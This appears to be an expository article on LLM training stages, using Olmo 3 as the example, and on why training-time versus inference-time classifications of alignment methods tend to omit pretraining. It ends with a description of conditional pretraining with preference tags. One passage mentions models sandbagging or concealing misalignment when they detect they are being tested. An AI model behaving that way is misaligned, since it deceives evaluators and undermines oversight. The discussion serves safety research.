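# Alignment during pretraining, and why sorting methods into training-time and inference-time tends to leave it out

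## How a language model is trained, and where alignment methods act

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers turn such networks into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude through several stages of training, which serve different purposes and differ enormously in size. Alignment is the effort to make the resulting system behave as intended. The developer, the user and people outside the conversation can want different things, so any claim that a model is aligned assumes a particular target, for example that it follows instructions, or that it refuses to help with a weapon but helps with homework.

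Researchers commonly sort alignment methods by whether they change the model during training or steer it during use. Understanding what that sorting covers requires knowing the stages of training, and most developers publish little about theirs. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes nearly everything. Its post *Olmo 3* (20 November 2025) announced a family of open models, and the technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). They are small compared with the leading commercial systems, but the order of their training stages is broadly the usual one.

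### Pretraining and midtraining

Training begins with tokens. A simple program cuts text into common words and fragments of words, and the model receives a document only as a sequence of these. In next-token prediction, the model takes in the tokens up to some point and gives a probability to each candidate for the next one; the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a document of T tokens, the quantity to bring down is

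loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A position adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true or false, kind or cruel. Training makes the model better at predicting whatever text the developers supply, so anyone who wants to influence the model's behaviour at this stage has to change either the text or the formula.

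Pretraining applies this objective to a large body of text. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained their 7-billion-parameter model on 5.93 trillion tokens and their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion. The mix is 76 per cent web pages, 14 per cent academic PDFs and 7 per cent computer code, and the rest is mathematical pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias.

To select the training data, the team started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, adult sites, length, repetition and language cut this to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the pages into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. The second classifier's examples of good text included question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations, so it probably favours pages that read a little like an assistant's answers. To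 set the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared their results on benchmark tasks. The final mixture had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web naturally contains. The closest things to safety measures were the blocklist of adult sites and a step that removed PDFs with private information, which made up 4.9 per cent of the PDF pool at that point. Most of the other choices serve to improve the model's capabilities.

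Midtraining uses the same objective as pretraining but different text. Olmo 3's midtraining mix is 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining amount. About a third is higher-quality web pages and PDFs. Most of the rest is synthetic, meaning another language model wrote or rewrote it: mathematics problems with solutions (19 per cent of the mix), questions and answers (14 per cent), worked-out reasoning (8 per cent) and instructions with responses (6 per cent). Code is another 20 per cent, half of it synthetic. The effect was large for such a short stage, with the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rising from 23.5 to 59.8.

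A further run of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, increased the maximum text length the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Two thirds of the data for this run came from the midtraining mix, so it makes sense to count it as part of midtraining. Terminology varies, though. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, placed its specialised late data in the "annealing phase of pretraining", the last stretch of a run, when the adjustments to the weights shrink.

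The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, because exam papers look like that. This caused a problem in one of the team's own experiments, where the midtraining data contained the special markers that open and close a turn in a chat. The base model began to produce those markers in its answers, which disrupted the automatic grading so badly that its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0. The team removed the markers from the midtraining data and left them for the next stage.

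Ettinger and colleagues used a suite of 43 tasks in science, general knowledge, question answering, mathematics and code to guide the development of their base model. They report a safety score in their main results only for the post-trained models, although training the base model took more than 90 per cent of all the computation. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, and about 47 of those days went to pretraining and midtraining.

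### Post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after that point to make an assistant. Ai2 used the same base to make Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, in that order.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts, pair each with the kind of response they want, and train the model to predict the response. The training loss is still next-token prediction, but every example now shows an assistant doing its job. The 32-billion-parameter Think model was fine-tuned on 2.25 million examples, and other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the responses. The team set a limit of 32,000 tokens when it completed unfinished reasoning traces. Even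 if every example were that long, the full set would total about 72 billion tokens, or 1.3 per cent of the number used in pretraining.

Mathematics and code dominate this set. About 86,000 prompts, just under 4 per cent, come from three safety collections, which include harmful requests and attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. Only 290 prompts concern the model's identity. Before training the larger model, the team removed responses in which a model called itself something other than Olmo.

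A demonstration shows one acceptable answer but doesn't show which of two plausible answers is better. Preference optimisation adds this information. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The reward model only approximates what people want, and the language model can learn to exploit the approximation, for instance by writing longer responses.

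Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It takes a prompt x, a preferred response a and a rejected response b, and minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) − log π(b|x)/π₀(b|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of it from before this stage, σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting for how tightly the copy holds the model back. The loss falls when training raises the preferred response, relative to the copy, by more than the rejected one.

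The Think model's preference data contain 200,000 such pairs, and no person ranked them. The team had a strong model (Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters) write the preferred response and a much weaker one (0.6 billion) write the rejected response, assuming the first would nearly always be better. The improvement came from the contrast between the two responses. When the team fine-tuned a development version on the strong model's responses alone, its average over ten benchmarks dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to make it prefer those same responses to the weak ones, the average rose to 72.9.

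Reinforcement learning comes last. The model produces several answers to one prompt, a checker scores each of them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For mathematics the checker compares the result with a known answer, for code it runs tests, and for open conversation another language model acts as judge and gives a mark between 0 and 1. The signal for each answer is its own reward minus the average of its group:

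A = r − mean(r)

If one of four attempts is correct, it receives +0.75 and each of the others receives −0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the team discards it. The Think model's set contains about 105,000 prompts in instruction following, mathematics, code and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

The number of prompts understates the size of this stage, because the model writes its own training text, averaging more than 14,000 tokens an answer. After the first release, Ai2 continued the run for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension alone works out to about 12 per cent as much processor time as the main pretraining run. The imbalance between the stages in Olmo 3 is still very large, but it is smaller in computation than in data.

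### The model in use

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and only the input and the method of drawing tokens from the probabilities can change. Ettinger and colleagues tested their assistants with a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a cut-off of 0.95, which restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95 per cent.

Prompting is the simplest way to steer the model at this point. A developer places a system prompt ahead of the user's message, containing rules, a role or a few example answers, and the model continues from that text. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, receives descriptions of the tools it may call in its system prompt. In guided decoding, a second scorer, such as a reward model or a classifier, rates candidate continuations while the model generates, and the software shifts the choice towards those with high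 ratings. A developer can also have the finished draft checked and corrected before the user sees it. These are the main forms of inference-time alignment, and none of them changes the weights.

### Capability and propensity

Developers can intervene to change a model's capability or its propensity. Capability is what the model is able to do, such as solve a differential equation or set out a synthesis route for a toxin. Propensity is what it tends to do, whether or not someone asks. A model that knows the synthesis route but refuses to give it has the capability without the propensity. Developers can target the capability by removing the chemistry from the training text, or the propensity by training the model to refuse.

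The distinction matters in practice when anyone can download a model's weights, as with Olmo 3, because they can train the model further and undo its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release.

Capability and propensity are harder to measure separately than to define. Casper and Mindermann ask for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Such a model might understate what it can do ("sandbagging"), and the tester would then mistake a propensity for a lack of capability. It might also conceal its misalignment, and the tester would then misjudge its propensities.

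Olmo 3 is a milder example of the same difficulty. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model starting from the fine-tuned Think model. During this fine-tuning, the safety score rose from 65.8 to 89.5, while the score on a 2024 competition mathematics exam fell from 69.6 to 6.7. The model is unlikely to have lost that much mathematical ability. The Instruct data had taught it to answer briefly, without the long reasoning such problems require, and after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning the mathematics score recovered to 44.3. A benchmark score reflects both ability and habit, and the score alone does not show how much each contributes.

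A technique's name also doesn't settle whether it changes a model's alignment or its capabilities. Researchers have mostly used preference optimisation to align models with human values, but Ettinger and colleagues used it on the Think model chiefly to improve reasoning. The extended reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 Think had no safety category among its prompts, yet it coincided with a rise in the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6.

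### The two-way classification

People usually divide alignment methods into two classes. Training-time methods change the weights, and the standard examples are supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. Inference-time methods leave the weights alone and steer the output during use with prompts, guided decoding or correction. The table shows where these examples fall in the pipeline, with the amounts Ettinger and colleagues give for the 32-billion-parameter Think model.

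| Stage | Objective | Amount | Usual examples of alignment methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next-token prediction | 5.5 trillion tokens | None |
| Midtraining, with the extension to longer texts | Next-token prediction | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, averaged, then 100 billion more | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Next-token prediction on chosen responses | 2.25 million examples | Training-time: instruction and safety demonstrations |
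| Preference optimisation | Raise preferred responses over rejected ones | 200,000 pairs | Training-time: DPO, RLHF |
| Reinforcement learning | Raise the reward from a checker or judge | About 105,000 prompts | Training-time: the second half of RLHF |
| Use | None; the weights stay fixed | No training data | Inference-time: prompts, guided decoding, correction |

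## How surveys classify alignment methods, and what they do with pretraining

The table of training stages above lists no usual alignment methods for pretraining or midtraining, although both are stages of training. This gap is easier to explain if we treat classification as a procedure in which someone asks a question about each method and sorts the method by the answer. A small change in the question can put the same method in a different category.

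Suppose a developer deletes descriptions of nerve agents from the web pages that a model will learn from. The deletion is a training-time method if that class includes every method that affects the weights, because the model ends up with different weights than it would otherwise have had. But if the class includes only fine-tuning, and the only other class is inference-time, the deletion has to go under inference-time, where it makes no sense.

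A scheme can also omit pretraining or absorb it. If no pretraining-stage intervention appears among the headings or examples, readers may never learn that anyone intervenes at that stage. A scheme that absorbs pretraining files such interventions under training, next to RLHF and DPO. Readers can then find these methods, but they can't tell from the label that the methods act on trillions of tokens of web text rather than a few hundred thousand preference pairs.

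### The two-way classification in papers about inference

*MetaAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides alignment methods into training-time and inference-time. It takes this division from an earlier 2024 paper by Wang and others, whose method extracts a steering vector (a direction in the model's internal activity) from preference data and uses it to guide the output. *MetaAlign* describes training-time alignment as making the model learn predefined preferences during training. Its examples are standard ones, such as DPO for training-time alignment and guided decoding for inference-time alignment.

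They describe pretraining in their introduction as the source of the model's knowledge. They add that a model that has only been pretrained usually makes a poor assistant and so needs alignment. In this picture, alignment begins after pretraining has produced the model.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which training-time methods modify the model's parameters so that it internalises the desired behaviour during training. Pretraining on filtered or tagged text would fit this definition, but the paper's examples are all RLHF, DPO and refinements of these, such as a version of DPO that concentrates on the tokens with the clearest preference signal. Its background section lists pretraining as the first of three training phases, before supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, but describes it only as learning to predict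 text.

The same paper contains a result that makes the earlier phases hard to ignore. Berdoz and colleagues show that preference optimisation, even when it works perfectly, preserves some of the leanings of the model it started from. For a better answer a and a worse answer b to a prompt x,

log π\*(a|x)/π\*(b|x) = log π₀(a|x)/π₀(b|x) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

where π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, π\* the ideal model after preference optimisation, r the true reward, and β the same setting as in DPO. Suppose β is 0.1 and the better answer has a reward advantage of 0.2. The last term is then 2, which multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by about 7.4. If the starting model considered the worse answer ten times as likely, the optimised model will still prefer the worse answer. No error in the reward is needed for this to happen.

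Berdoz and colleagues deal with the problem during generation. Their method keeps the models from before and after DPO. At each step it discards tokens that the later model finds implausible and picks, from the rest, the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. Some of the leaning presumably comes from pretraining, since supervised fine-tuning is so much smaller. One could also try to change it there, but neither of their two categories includes an example of this.

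*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides alignment methods into training-time methods; assisted inference, in which developers train a weaker model to guide a stronger one; and tuning-free methods, which need no additional training. It defines training-time alignment as training the model itself on datasets and then freezing its parameters for use. Taken literally, this definition covers pretraining, but the examples are again RLHF, DPO and their relatives, along with Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback according to written principles.

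All three papers propose a way of adapting a model to preferences while it is in use, and they distinguish training-time from inference-time alignment when comparing their proposal with earlier work. In that comparison, training-time alignment is the resource-intensive alternative. MetaAlign describes the problem as having to train the model again when preferences change. Fine-tuning is the right comparison here, since hardly anyone would repeat a whole pretraining run because a user wanted bolder writing. The omission of pretraining therefore does not show that the researchers considered it and judged it unimportant. However, a reader who treats the background section of such a paper as a survey of all alignment methods will be misled.

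### A decision tree that asks about fine-tuning

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn the division into an explicit procedure. Their subject is how to fit one model to many people who want different things. Formally, they look for a separate policy (a way of responding) for each user u:

π\*ᵤ = arg max E[ r(x, y, u) ]

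Here x is the user's request, y is the response, and r is a reward that measures how well the response suits the user u. The average runs over requests and the policy's responses. The reward depends on u as well as on x and y because an expert and a beginner can ask the same question and need different answers.

A diagram in the survey helps the reader choose a class of methods. The first question is whether there is feedback from users. If there isn't, the diagram leads to user modelling, for instance a memory of facts about the person. If there is, the next question is "Fine-tuning?", where yes leads to training-time methods and no leads to inference-time methods.

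Deleting text about nerve agents from the pretraining data uses no feedback from users, so the tree puts this method under user modelling after one question, which is clearly wrong. A developer might instead mark pretraining documents with the ratings that different groups of users gave them, and later supply the mark for the group a user belongs to. This method uses feedback but no fine-tuning, because the marks were in the text from the beginning. The tree therefore puts it on the inference-time side, with prompting and guided decoding, although the model did all its learning during pretraining.

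It would be unfair to attribute that conclusion to Xie and colleagues, who call the tree "over-simplified" and offer it as a guide to personalisation, a task for which few people would start a new pretraining run. Their text also classifies the imagined method better than their diagram does. It defines inference-time methods as ones that adjust decoding without changing the model's parameters, which excludes the imagined method. A model pretrained on group marks would fit quite well in the survey's training-time subclass for single models that adapt to preferences stated in the input.

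The mistake is using "fine-tuning" to mean "training", which works only as long as everyone assumes that the base model has already been trained. That is true for most people who personalise a model, because they start from one that someone else has pretrained. A developer who is still assembling the pretraining data needs the broader word, "training".

### Methods that fit on both sides

Even the broader question of whether a method changes the weights produces awkward results. MetaAlign is presented as inference-time alignment, yet it uses supervised fine-tuning and DPO to train the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 38,900 examples. Each example starts with a "meta-prompt", which has one field for the company that provides the model and one for the user. Either field can state a preference, and the response in the example follows it.

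The harmful-request examples teach the model to pay attention to those fields. The provider and user can each put safety first, put helpfulness first, or express no preference, which makes nine combinations. The team gave each combination 800 harmful requests of its own and used another 800 in all nine, for a total of 14,400 examples. Because the right response to a shared request depends on the meta-prompt, the model cannot tell from the request alone whether to refuse. After training, a developer can change the model's priorities by editing the meta-prompt, without changing the weights again.

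MetaAlign is a training-time method if methods are sorted by when the model learns, but an inference-time method if they are sorted by when someone chooses the preference. Zhang and colleagues use the second criterion to distinguish their method from earlier work. That is reasonable, but it puts RLHF and MetaAlign in different classes even though both change the weights through post-training. Conditional pretraining, which Korbak and others tested in 2023, raises the same issue because the model learns the tags during pretraining and a developer supplies the "good" tag at generation.

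Amulet's group of assisted inference methods has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues concede that these methods are essentially the same as training-time methods, because someone still has to train the smaller model. They also describe one method in the group as combining the parameters of a small model with those of a large one. That method would not count as inference-time if the large model's weights have to stay fixed.

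*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, defines inference-time methods even more broadly. It covers seven kinds of control: preparing the prompt and its context, screening inputs and outputs, changing how the software chooses tokens, editing internal activity, unlearning, pruning, and coordinating several models. Unlearning removes information or behaviours from a trained model, often through further training. Pruning removes weights or larger components, so it always changes the model. The preprint classes both as inference-time because they happen after the original training has finished. Berdoz and colleagues' definition would class unlearning by further training as training-time.

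The preprint groups data curation with supervised alignment and preference optimisation as train-time methods. This absorbs pretraining into a broader category, since "data curation" can cover both filtering pretraining data and cleaning up fine-tuning examples. The preprint describes train-time methods as shaping the model's default behaviour, which inference-time methods then constrain in a particular situation. That is also a sensible way to think about pretraining, although the paper applies it to train-time methods as a whole and focuses on what comes after pretraining.

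### Surveys that begin with a finished base model

Some surveys reasonably leave out pretraining because it falls outside their subject. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, are a more telling case because they set out to survey alignment techniques for language models in general. They call supervised fine-tuning and RLHF the two dominant training paradigms and give each its own section. Other sections cover DPO and feedback from AI systems, more efficient forms of fine-tuning, brain-inspired methods, uncertainty, and how leading developers align their models. No section in their outline is about intervening during pretraining.

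Lu and colleagues' account of the field's history suggests a reason. They treat InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 family of models, as the practical breakthrough in alignment. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment techniques can matter more than scale, and they describe the InstructGPT procedure (demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning) as the industry standard. The result is good evidence that post-training works. But OpenAI did not compare InstructGPT with a base model whose pretraining text had been changed to improve alignment, so the result doesn't show whether that would have worked as well, or whether combining the two would have worked better.

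Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, contrast fine-tuning with methods that need little or no training. They sort the training-free methods into pre-decoding, in-decoding and post-decoding. Pre-decoding methods change the prompt or check the input before the model begins to answer, and are unrelated to pretraining. The survey discusses training mainly as the more resource-intensive alternative, and treats fine-tuning as its traditional form. Pan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can damage what the model already knows, and that outsiders cannot fine-tune a model if the developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders are even less able to change how that model was pretrained, so leaving out pretraining matters little for readers in that position.

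One of the findings they rely on nevertheless suggests that pretraining matters. The URIAL method puts a system prompt and three example answers before the user's question and gives all of this to a base model. Pan and colleagues report that URIAL can match the performance of fine-tuned models at a much lower cost. *Factors That Support Grounded Responses in LLM Conversations* (Iwashima, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system prompt and examples take up about 1,011 tokens, and that the method works best with well-pretrained models such as Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B.

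If a thousand tokens can get a base model to behave like an assistant, the model must have learned most of that behaviour beforehand. The inference-time method in effect depends on good pretraining, but neither survey's scheme has a place for improving alignment during pretraining. It is uncertain how far this argument extends. The example answers mostly show tone, structure and careful handling of sensitive questions, and a model could pick those up from a prompt while still behaving badly in situations unlike the examples.

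Iwashima and colleagues conducted a rapid review, a literature review with a shortened procedure, on how to keep a model's answers on topic and factually grounded. They sort methods into three phases of the model's life cycle: inference-time, post-training and reinforcement learning. They leave out pretraining and list reinforcement learning separately, although developers normally carry it out as part of post-training.

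The survey's published search procedure shows where a pretraining paper would have dropped out. The survey searched three databases for work from 2020 to 2025, using a query that contained "post-training" but no word for pretraining. The query also excluded terms beginning with "value", which may have removed many papers about human values. The search returned 442 documents, or 353 without duplicates. Screening the titles reduced these to 70, screening the abstracts to 26, and reading the full papers to 23.

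When screening abstracts, the team scored each paper on five questions, with one point for a yes and half a point for a partial yes, and kept papers with at least 4.5 points. One question was whether the paper considers alignment applied to post-training models without fine-tuning. A paper about filtering pretraining data would presumably get no point there, so it could score at most 4 and would be excluded. But the team cannot have applied the questions exactly as worded, because another question gave points to papers that were not about fine-tuning or inference-time methods, and the 23 papers they kept include many on both. However they applied the questions, their phases describe the papers they selected, and they were not looking for work on pretraining.

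### Classifications that name the phase

Safety reports with a wider scope are more likely to mention pretraining, though in different ways. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of the evidence on advanced AI, divides development into stages from data collection to monitoring after release, with pretraining and fine-tuning as separate stages. These stages describe how developers build a system, and a report can distinguish them without classifying its safeguards by stage.

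The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safeguards into model training, product deployment and monitoring after deployment. Under training safeguards, it discusses removing harmful knowledge from pretraining data before it turns to RLHF, but its top-level categories don't separate this method from the rest of training.

Within that class, they make a more useful distinction between keeping a model from developing a dangerous capability and training a model to resist misuse when it may already have that capability. This is close to the distinction between capability and propensity, and it separates data filtering from RLHF more clearly than the word "training" does. But it doesn't cover changes developers can make to pretraining text to influence propensities, and the update discusses pretraining only as a way to remove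 harmful knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses three similar categories: techniques for developing safer models, monitoring and control during deployment, and monitoring of the wider ecosystem after deployment. Its summary table gives data curation its own row, which makes the method easier to find, but describes it as removing harmful data to keep a model from learning dangerous capabilities. That description leaves out other pretraining interventions, such as tagging the data or adding examples of good behaviour.

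The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes further and opens its part on building AI systems with a subsection on training data and pretraining methods. Casper and Mindermann write that these methods influence both capabilities and propensities. The subsection covers curating pretraining text and tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples, which could help developers decide what to curate. They note that experiments are expensive and easy to get wrong, and that it takes a long time to find out whether a change has worked. Filters also have to catch most of the harmful text in many languages without discarding much harmless text.

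The Consensus gives the subject its own subsection but also discusses data curation elsewhere. The other six subsections in that part are each about a goal or a kind of system, such as honesty, resistance to attacks, or AI agents. The subsection on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) presents data curation as a way to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and Mindermann also mention it alongside unlearning, as another way to limit harmful capabilities. The Consensus sorts research partly by stage and partly by purpose, so a pretraining filter, which has both, can fit under more than one heading.

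*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) follows the model's life cycle from pretraining to monitoring after release. It starts with training data curation because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's system prompt or output filter, and can also fine-tune it. A survey of open-weight risk therefore has to cover which safeguards would survive this, starting with what the model originally learned.

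The most detailed list is Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025*, which collects about 800 links on the year's work. It splits "iterative alignment", meaning nudging models through training, into a pretrain-time entry with 2 papers and a post-train-time entry with 16. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment as a whole, mainly in the post-training teams of AI companies. It also lists a pretraining safety team at OpenAI.

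The ratio of 2 to 16 understates the amount of work on pretraining, because the review lists related papers under other entries. Data filtering has 4 papers, and so does research on how stories about AI enter the training data and affect the way later models behave. Reducing harm from open-weight models, which the review describes as mainly a matter of changing pretraining data, has 5. With the original 2, these make 15, although some papers may appear in more than one entry and some may not be about pretraining. Counting related entries would also raise the post-training total, since unlearning alone has 18 papers and work on a model's character has 13.

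These numbers cover what the reviewers collected, not all the research that exists. The team processed every alignment paper on a major preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers publish, but they spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the topics. Still, the review shows that an author can list pretraining as a stage and then classify much of the relevant work by its purpose, so neither entry gives the full picture.

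Other classifications divide alignment by aim rather than by stage. An old distinction in AI safety separates outer alignment, which concerns specifying the right objective, from inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system pursues it. Pan and colleagues distinguish functional alignment, where the model performs its tasks accurately, from normative alignment, where it respects safety, ethics and its users' preferences. A pretraining method could serve any of these aims, so such a scheme can leave pretraining unmentioned without being incomplete.

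### Do most surveys leave pretraining out?

The table compares ten surveys, reviews and research agendas from 2025 and 2026, followed by the three methods papers that use a training-time class in their background sections. It classifies each work by its scheme (its headings, definitions and named examples), not by passing mentions of pretraining. "Absent" means the scheme includes no intervention during pretraining, even if the wording of a definition would allow one. "Absorbed" means the scheme places such an intervention in a broader training or development class. "Own place" means pretraining, or the curation of its data, has a separate heading or entry.

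| Work | Subject | Main division | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Personalised alignment | Training-time, inference-time, user modelling | Absent |
| Lu and colleagues | Alignment of language models in general | Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, then further techniques | Absent |
| Pan and colleagues | Training-free alignment | Before, during and after decoding, in contrast to fine-tuning | Absent |
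| Iwashima and colleagues | Grounded answers in conversation | Inference-time, post-training, reinforcement learning | Absent |
| *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* | Control after training | Train-time, and three tiers of inference-time control | Absorbed, as data curation |
| Bengio and colleagues | Technical safeguards and risk management | Training, deployment, monitoring after deployment | Absorbed, as data filtering |
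| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Safety of general-purpose AI | Development, deployment, ecosystem monitoring | Absorbed, with a table row for data curation |
| Casper and Mindermann | Priorities for safety research | Assessment, development, control, societal resilience | Own place, within development |
| *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* | Open-weight models | Life cycle from pretraining to monitoring | Own place |
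| Arb Research | Technical AI safety in 2025 | Research agendas | Own place, and several related entries |
| Zhang and colleagues, MetaAlign | A method | Training-time, inference-time | Absent |
| Zhang and colleagues, Amulet | A method | Training-time, assisted inference, tuning-free | Absent |
| Berdoz and colleagues | A method | Training-time, inference-time | Absent |

Of the ten surveys and agendas, four omit pretraining, three absorb it and three give it a place. These counts do not support the claim that most surveys leave pretraining out, unless absorbing it counts as leaving it out, which would raise the number to seven. Neither figure means much, because the works were not selected at random. Some are in the table because they use the two-way classification or something close to it, and others because they name pretraining. A different selection could easily reverse the result.

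The rows are not fully independent either. Casper and Mindermann, two of the three lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, also helped write Bengio and colleagues' update, and the 2026 report continues the same series. It isn't surprising that these documents focus on similar topics.

Whether a survey includes pretraining depends largely on its subject. Three of the four that omit it are about personalisation, training-free methods or grounded conversation, where a new pretraining run is rarely an option. Only Lu and colleagues omit it from a survey of language model alignment as a whole. The works that include it are mostly about AI safety more broadly, and several discuss what happens when someone tries to remove a safeguard. The omission is therefore easiest to find in papers on aligning a model with its users' preferences, and someone who read only those would think that alignment starts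 once the base model is finished.

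## Marking pretraining text with preference tags and safety comments

Developers can start to align a model while it is still learning to predict text, without necessarily removing anything from the data. In conditional pretraining, they tag each piece of text by how acceptable it is, train the model on the tagged text, and supply the "good" tag when they want the model to write. The founding study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), compared tagging with four other ways of using the same judgements and with the usual practice of correcting a model after pretraining.

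### How tagging works

Korbak and colleagues first cut each document into segments: sentences in ordinary prose, lines in computer code. A reward function R gives every segment a score. For offensive language, they took a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic and used the negative of that probability, so a harmless sentence scores close to 0 and a vicious one close to −1. Each segment xᵢ then receives a tag cᵢ, depending on whether its score reaches a threshold t:

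cᵢ = "good" if R(xᵢ) ≥ t, and "bad" otherwise

A program inserts each tag in front of its segment, and the model trains on the result with ordinary next-token prediction. For a document of n segments, the loss is

loss = −log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

where π is the probability the model gives to the whole tagged sequence. The model learns which words tend to follow each tag. It also learns to predict the tags themselves, which is a nuisance later, since it might write a "bad" tag in the middle of an answer and carry on accordingly. Korbak and colleagues therefore began each text with the "good" tag and set the probability of both tags to zero from then on. (For code, they blocked only "bad" and deleted the extra "good" tags afterwards.) They also left a random 1 per cent of sentences untagged during training. This slightly improved the model's general capabilities, probably because it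 had then seen some text without tags.

Without a tag, a model has to work out from the context what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as a sum over the possible kinds, f:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Suppose an insult is the next word with probability 0.2 in a hostile forum thread and 0.001 in a polite one. If the prompt makes the two kinds of thread equally likely, the insult has a probability of about 0.1. Whoever writes the prompt can change this probability, because a few hostile sentences are enough to shift p(f | context), where f is the kind of thread. A model that receives f as an input doesn't have to infer it from the prompt, so setting f to "polite" ideally lowers the probability to 0.001. In practice, a hostile prompt still has some influence on a tagged model.

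The classifier will mislabel some documents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are toxic, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 90 toxic documents and 45 harmless ones. The remaining 865 documents form the "good" set, and 10 of them, about 1.2 per cent, are toxic. Filtering would discard all 135 flagged documents. Tagging keeps them as labelled examples, so the model can still learn facts and vocabulary from them, including from the 45 harmless ones. Both methods leave the 10 missed toxic documents in the "good" set.

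Researchers were tagging pretraining text before anyone thought of using tags for alignment. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text with "control codes" that mostly named the text's source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a product review under one code and a horror story under another. The codes came from information already attached to the text, so nobody had to score it. Korbak and colleagues used tags to rate text instead of describing it, and found that tags worked substantially better on single segments than on whole documents.

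### Five ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues tested tagging on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses and social security numbers, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, the official style guide. They used an automatic detector to count personal information and a checking program to count PEP8 violations per character.

All their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, either from the Pile, a public text collection, or from Python files on GitHub. To measure how well a model satisfied the preference, the team sampled 4,096 short texts from it and averaged their "misalignment scores", which are the negative of the reward. They estimated capability by measuring how far the model's probabilities were from those of GPT-3, a far larger model. The table lists the five objectives, which each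 replace or modify ordinary pretraining.

| Objective | What happens to text with a low score | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | The model learns from it with a "bad" tag in front | The only method among the best trade-offs on all three tasks |
| Filtering | The developer drops the whole document if its average score is too low, and repeats the others to fill the budget | Best or second-best alignment, but the largest loss of capability on personal information and code |
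| Unlikelihood training | Training pushes down the probability p of each of its tokens by raising log(1 − p) | Large improvement on toxicity, small on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | The model learns from it with a smaller weight, exp(R/β) | Slight improvement, significant loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, except that the weight depends on R minus the model's own estimate of R | Slight improvement, significant loss of capability |

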